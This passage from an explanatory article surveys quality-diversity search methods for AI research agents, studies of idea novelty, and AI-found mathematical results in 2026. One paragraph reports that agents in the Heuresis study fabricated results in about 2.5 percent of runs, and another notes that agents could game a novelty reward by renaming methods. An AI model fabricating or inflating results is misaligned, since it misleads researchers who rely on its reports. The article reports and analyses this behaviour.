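The search first picks the large convolutional network and halves its filters. This produces a small convolutional network with 90 percent accuracy, which replaces the one with 88 percent. Next, the search picks this small network and swaps its filters for a transformer's layers. Accuracy drops to 79 percent, but the search keeps the program because the cell for small transformers is empty. Finally, it picks the small transformer and enlarges it. The new program reaches 94 percent, replaces the large transformer and becomes the most accurate of all.

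An ordinary keep-or-discard loop would have thrown away the 79 percent program. Mouret and Clune argue that good solutions often descend from ones like this, kept in other cells. In their experiments with neural networks and soft robots, MAP-Elites also tended to find a better top solution than standard algorithms did, though Mouret and Clune describe the data as preliminary.

The map keeps a weaker method only if it differs from the stronger ones in a feature that the map records. If someone invents a new way to train small convolutional networks and the first attempt reaches 85 percent, it loses to the 90 percent network in the same cell. So the user has to know in advance which differences will matter, which is hard when the aim is to find a method nobody has thought of.

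### Novelty search and islands

Novelty search ignores the score while it searches. In its usual form, it rewards a solution x for its average distance from the k most similar solutions found so far,

N(x) = (1/k) Σ d(b(x), b_i),

where b(x) describes how x behaves, the b_i describe its nearest neighbours, and d is a distance that the user defines. The search stops when some solution happens to solve the task. According to Mouret and Clune, this can beat a score-driven search when the route to the best solution leads through poor ones, but it works badly when there are very many ways to behave. A training script can fail in countless different ways, and novelty search would reward each new one.

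A third approach divides the programs into separate populations, or islands. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that each island runs its own search and sometimes receives the best solutions from the others. The islands may start out alike if one model supplies all the ideas, as with delayed sharing in a team.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

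AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to make the changes that older evolutionary algorithms made at random. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, picks some of the better ones, has the model rewrite them, and scores the results with a fixed piece of code. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers mention MAP-Elites and islands only briefly. The open-source version, OpenEvolve, uses both, with a separate map on each island.

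Such precautions guard against a failure that *OR-Agent* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls "population ruin". A program with a good score takes over the population, but it is fragile, perhaps because it barely finishes within the time limit. When its descendants fail, the alternatives are already gone.

The features in these maps are often crude. In *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for ranking search results, the features are code length and edit distance from other programs, meaning how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses similar features, along with performance, in a system with up to 25 programs on five islands. Two programs can use the same method at very different lengths, so a full map doesn't guarantee a variety of methods.

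The evidence on whether the maps improve results is mixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two kinds of map with a simple list of the best programs and found that its system surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with a map. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, starting with a greedy search and adding OpenEvolve's components one at a time. They tested 30 harnesses with four open models on three mathematical problems, such as packing circles, using more than 3.1 million model outputs.

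No harness was reliably best, and the full versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler ones. Occasionally building on a random earlier program helped in some cases and hurt in others. For each combination of model and problem, Gupta and colleagues compared the best of five runs with the best of five greedy runs, repeatedly drawing the runs from a pool of 30 or 100. This repeated sampling makes their result more dependable than most comparisons of harnesses, but the models were fairly weak (3 to 120 billion parameters), and all three problems reward numerical improvement. Starting several harnesses, stopping the weak runs early and giving their budget to the others worked better.

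*Can LLM Agents Discover?* also found that the search rule made little lasting difference. With Qwen3-32B on three tasks, greedy search began with the most creative solutions, but within a few rounds creativity had fallen to similar levels under greedy, tree and evolutionary search. The paper attributes this to the rest of the harness, including how it changes solutions and what it shows the model.

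### Six search strategies compared

These studies mostly measured scores, but *Heuresis* (Antoniades, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) measured quality, diversity and novelty separately. Its six strategies were a greedy search, MAP-Elites, islands, Go-Explore (which returns to promising earlier results to explore from them), and two designed to seek out the unfamiliar, Curiosity and Omni. Agents used them to improve language-model pretraining, reinforcement learning, and methods for making a model forget selected material. The experiments produced 3,222 scored runs.

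An operator could use the strategies to steer the agents towards better-performing, more varied or more novel ideas. But no idea was rated "Original", and only a few had as little as "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. Only one of those few ranked in the top ten by quality, and none came close to the best scores from known recipes.

Antoniades and colleagues conclude that the strategies did not expand the frontier between quality and novelty. Rewarding novelty gave agents a different selection of ideas, but no better combination of the two qualities. Suppose one idea scores 90 for quality and 10 for novelty, and another scores 60 and 40. A search that finds more ideas like the second gains novelty but loses quality. Expanding the frontier would require an idea that scores, say, 80 and 40.

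Agents also fabricated results. The researchers confirmed 40 cases in 1,628 scored runs, about 2.5 percent. Fabrication is a particular danger for a search that looks for unusual successes, since an invented result can look like one. In a map of elites, a fabricated score could also stay in its cell indefinitely, because no legitimate program of that kind would beat it.

Ideas like these can still be useful to the agents, even when they are rated low for originality. In *Beyond Final Scores*, where only three of 252 solutions were novel, Li and colleagues also tested a harness that prompted the agent, after every five saved changes, to consider whether progress had stalled and a larger structural change was needed. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, a decades-old way to speed up code that it had not yet tried in that run, and its score rose from about 0.37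 to 0.68.

### Ideas that have to be both good and different

*IDEAgent* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to research proposals. Several agents revise each idea repeatedly, using criticism to fix its faults. To keep the ideas distinct, the system compares each one with completed ideas, their earlier versions and rejected proposals. Including the rejected proposals should stop the model from returning to the same weak idea under a new name.

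The paper's measure, Yield, is the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and all differ from one another. Suppose a system writes ten ideas and six pass. If four of the six are versions of one idea and the other two are distinct from it and from each other, the Yield is 3. It would be 0 if none of the ten passed, however varied they were, and 1 if all ten passed but were versions of the same idea.

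On 32 computer science topics, IDEAgent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best rival, and IDEAgent scored above zero on eight times as many topics. The rival must therefore have scored zero on at least 28 topics. A single acceptable idea is enough for a Yield of 1, so none of the rival's ideas on those topics passed the quality threshold. Much of IDEAgent's advantage may thus come from repairing ideas rather than from making them more varied. According to the paper's own analysis, repair and refinement made the ideas clearer and more rigorous without making them obvious.

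The system produced more ideas that were both acceptable and distinct, but Yield compares ideas with one another, not with everything already published. It also doesn't measure whether the proposed experiments would work.

Even simple coordination can make a set of ideas less repetitive. When Liu and colleagues asked a model for ideas for a packing problem separately, the five ideas they print all began by combining an item's value-to-weight ratio with a rule for excluding heavy items. When they asked for the ideas together, they got several different penalties and ways of measuring weight. Most of these still adjusted the same ratio, so the model varied the details more than the central approach.

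### Choosing which experiment to extend

A search can also abandon a good method because its first implementation was poor. ARTS, the system in which Juneja and colleagues used verbalized sampling, addresses this by having a model read the code and logs of earlier experiments before choosing which one to extend. The model judges whether a low score comes from a bad idea or a fixable mistake.

To classify brain activity, ARTS turned the recordings into images and trained a standard image network on them, reaching an error of 0.557. Two variations made the error worse (0.702 and 0.565). The logs showed that both networks were still improving when training ended, so ARTS kept the approach and eventually reduced the error to 0.467. AIRA, which chooses by score, began with a similar program and a lower error, 0.513. It then moved to other approaches and never returned to the first. Two programs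 descended from these other approaches had errors of 4.08 and 9.43.

Juneja and colleagues report that ARTS scored 15.3 percent higher than the strongest rival over 22 tasks and had the best result on 16 of them. Some leads were tiny, such as 0.551 to 0.549 for detecting ink on ancient scrolls. The comparison also favours ARTS because it used o3 to choose its experiments, while the rivals used Gemini 3 Flash both to choose experiments and to write code. When the researchers replaced o3 with other models on two hard tasks, no replacement reliably improved on the starting program. The stronger model may therefore explain much of the gain.

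ARTS explored more varied hypotheses than its rivals, but its successes used established methods. In one task, an agent had to navigate a maze it could only partly see. The textbook solution is a recurrent network, which can remember what it has already seen. In one run, o3 identified the need for memory three times, but each time a random draw meant to encourage variety selected something simpler from its list instead. A small model that trained on its own experiments during the search did develop a recurrent network and averaged 53.0 points, slightly above the best human score of 52.5.

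### Who decides what counts as different?

Every one of these systems needs a way to decide whether two methods differ. Juneja and colleagues measured variety in several ways, and the size of the gap between systems depended heavily on the measure:

| Measure of variety within a run | ARTS | AIRA | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over eight kinds of change, labelled by GPT-5.5 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 1.35 |
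| Entropy over kinds of change, labelled by keywords | 1.16 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Steps that tried a completely new hypothesis, labelled by hand | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| Average distance between hypotheses, by the words used | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

ARTS comes first on every measure, so its lead is fairly secure. But the size of that lead over AIRA ranges from modest to very large, and AIRA and MLEvolve swap places when the measure uses keywords instead of GPT-5.5. A search that used one of these measures as a reward would learn to score well on that measure. If it rewarded different words, an agent could score well by renaming its methods.

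Novelty is harder to judge than difference because the judge has to know what already exists. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's proposals are original. A model judging them correctly identifies 90 percent of the original ones but mistakes 5 percent of the others for original. Out of 10,000 proposals, it will reward 90 original ones and 495 unoriginal ones, so about 85 percent of the rewards will go to unoriginal proposals.

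If the same model proposes methods and judges their novelty, or if the two models were trained on similar text, the judge's mistakes will not be random. The judge will rate a method from an obscure paper as new if neither model has learned it. It will also rate two methods as the same if neither model detects the difference, and the search will discard one of them. The more strongly a search rewards novelty, the more it will favor methods that the judge wrongly rates as new.

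Looking up earlier work should help with forgotten papers, but it doesn't remove the problem. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) has models judge ideas using retrieved literature, but its developers consider originality their least validated score and have not yet asked experts to rate it. Letting agents search for their own sources made their ideas clearer, more specific and more feasible, but no more original by the benchmark's measure.

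How novel an idea seems also depends on what it is compared with. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tested five ways of choosing papers to show a model, and their ranking changed depending on whether novelty was measured against the supplied papers or the wider literature. When the models reasoned before answering, all five also led to sets of ideas that were 17 to 25 percent less varied than when the models were given no papers. Rewarding an agent for departing from the papers in its prompt can therefore still leave it repeatedly proposing something standard.

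The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out another weakness of scoring ideas one at a time. If a hundred agents all propose the same unpublished idea, each gets a high novelty score, although the group has produced only one idea. A measure for the whole group, such as entropy, would detect this. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), removing exact repeats raised the number of unique hypotheses, but broader coverage came from changing how the system chose its experiments.

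For some purposes, running the programs and comparing their results could replace the judge. Two image classifiers could count as different if they misclassify different pictures, regardless of their code or descriptions. This would suit a team whose members check one another's answers. But this test can't show whether a method is original, since two old methods can also make different errors.

Human judgments of novelty can also be ambiguous. *The Station* (2025), a shared environment for research agents, reports methods that go beyond recombining what the models had learned. Its example is a way of merging measurements of single cells from different experiments. The agents took account of how densely the data points cluster, a concept from another area of data analysis. One reviewer could call this an original method and another a transfer of a known one. The company Prime Intellect saw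 no fundamentally new methods when it tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without internet access. All the successful ingredients resembled published ones. The models could not have copied them from the web, but their training data probably contained the same ideas.

### Mathematics in 2026

New methods are rare in these experiments, yet in 2026 AI models settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Evolutionary systems had already made progress in mathematics, but *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) notes that most problems in one such body of work involved finding tighter bounds on a number. OpenEvolve had much more trouble constructing bijections, which are rules that pair off the members of two sets with none left over.

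In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected this number to grow only slightly faster than n, as it does for points in a suitably scaled grid. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026).

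By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the Fable counterexample extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

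OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on October 18 and that a version for the proof checker Lean followed the next day.

These results show that language models can reach conclusions nobody had written down. The models may not have invented new methods, though, because a proof can reach a new result by combining known techniques. Tao's remark implies that the search for the counterexample was better than blind trial, but skilful use of existing algebra could have guided it.

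The different incentives may explain much of the contrast with the benchmarks. An agent building an image classifier can get a good score with a familiar method, so it has little to gain from trying a new one. On a famous open problem, the obvious uses of familiar methods have already failed. Success is also easier to recognise, since a proof checker can confirm a proof without judging whether its method is original. The models also differed, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the type of task alone.

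Readers also can't tell from a finished proof how similar the failed attempts were. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 attempts at a conjecture. In 990 of them, the model follows the same hopeless approach, and in the other ten it tries something different. If one of the ten succeeds, the published proof looks the same as if all 1,000 attempts had been different, even though the laboratory spent 99 percent of its effort on one bad idea. On another conjecture, all 1,000 attempts might follow a single hopeless approach, and there would be no proof to publish.

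To find out which situation is typical, laboratories would have to report how many attempts they made on each problem, solved or unsolved, and group the failed attempts by their central idea. Those records would also show whether asking for different approaches had helped, or whether the successful attempt just used the usual approach more carefully.
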